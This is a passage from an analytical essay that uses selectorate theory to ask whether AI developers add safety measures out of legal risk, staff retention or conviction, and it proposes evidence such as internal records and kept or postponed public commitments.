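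Selectorate theory adds most where coalition members had a personal stake. If OpenAI paused partly to keep its researchers, that is a direct example of a leader giving essential supporters what they want. If it paused because its leaders and staff sincerely feared what the models might do, members' convictions mattered more than the coalition's size. The public record doesn't establish the motive, and the same people may have had both.

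The selection of cases also favors the prediction. Lawsuits and break-ins attract reporters, so safeguards that followed one are easy to find. Outsiders may never have heard of safeguards that a developer quietly added before anyone complained. The developers' own accounts have the opposite bias. For example, Anthropic explained its April effort in a post written after the July incidents, while preparing for an expected stock market listing.

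### What would tell them apart?

Legal risk is the easiest explanation to test. If a developer introduces a safeguard everywhere at once, including in countries where nobody can sue or fine it, fear of the law is a poor explanation. Conviction is a poor explanation when the safeguard appears only where a law requires it, as with X's decision to block some images only where they were illegal.

Internal documents would help establish the order of events. For example, the date of a budget request for parental controls would help show whether the Raine lawsuit prompted them. Such documents may become public through court cases. Records of rejected proposals would be even more useful, because they would include measures that would have protected users but never found a sponsor.

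Anthropic's stock market listing should make employees' threats to leave more believable, so it can be used to test whether those threats drive safety research. If they do, the company should spend more on the topics its researchers value, without a new law or incident to explain the increase. That spending should fall if researchers become easier to replace, perhaps because AI does more of their work. A coalition that funded the research out of conviction would have no reason to cut it when that happened.

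Commitments published in advance provide a fair test of whether developers act from conviction. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which need large efforts across the company. Outsiders can see which goals the company keeps when they become expensive. If it meets those that protect its models from theft and postpones those that mostly protect other people, the prediction will be better supported than it is now.

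To isolate the effect of coalition size, researchers would need a developer that gained or lost essential supporters while its customers, legal risks and leader stayed the same. They would also need audited figures for staff and computing time, broken down by whom each measure protects. There are only five leading American developers, and two are under founders nobody can remove, so such a comparison may not be possible for many years.
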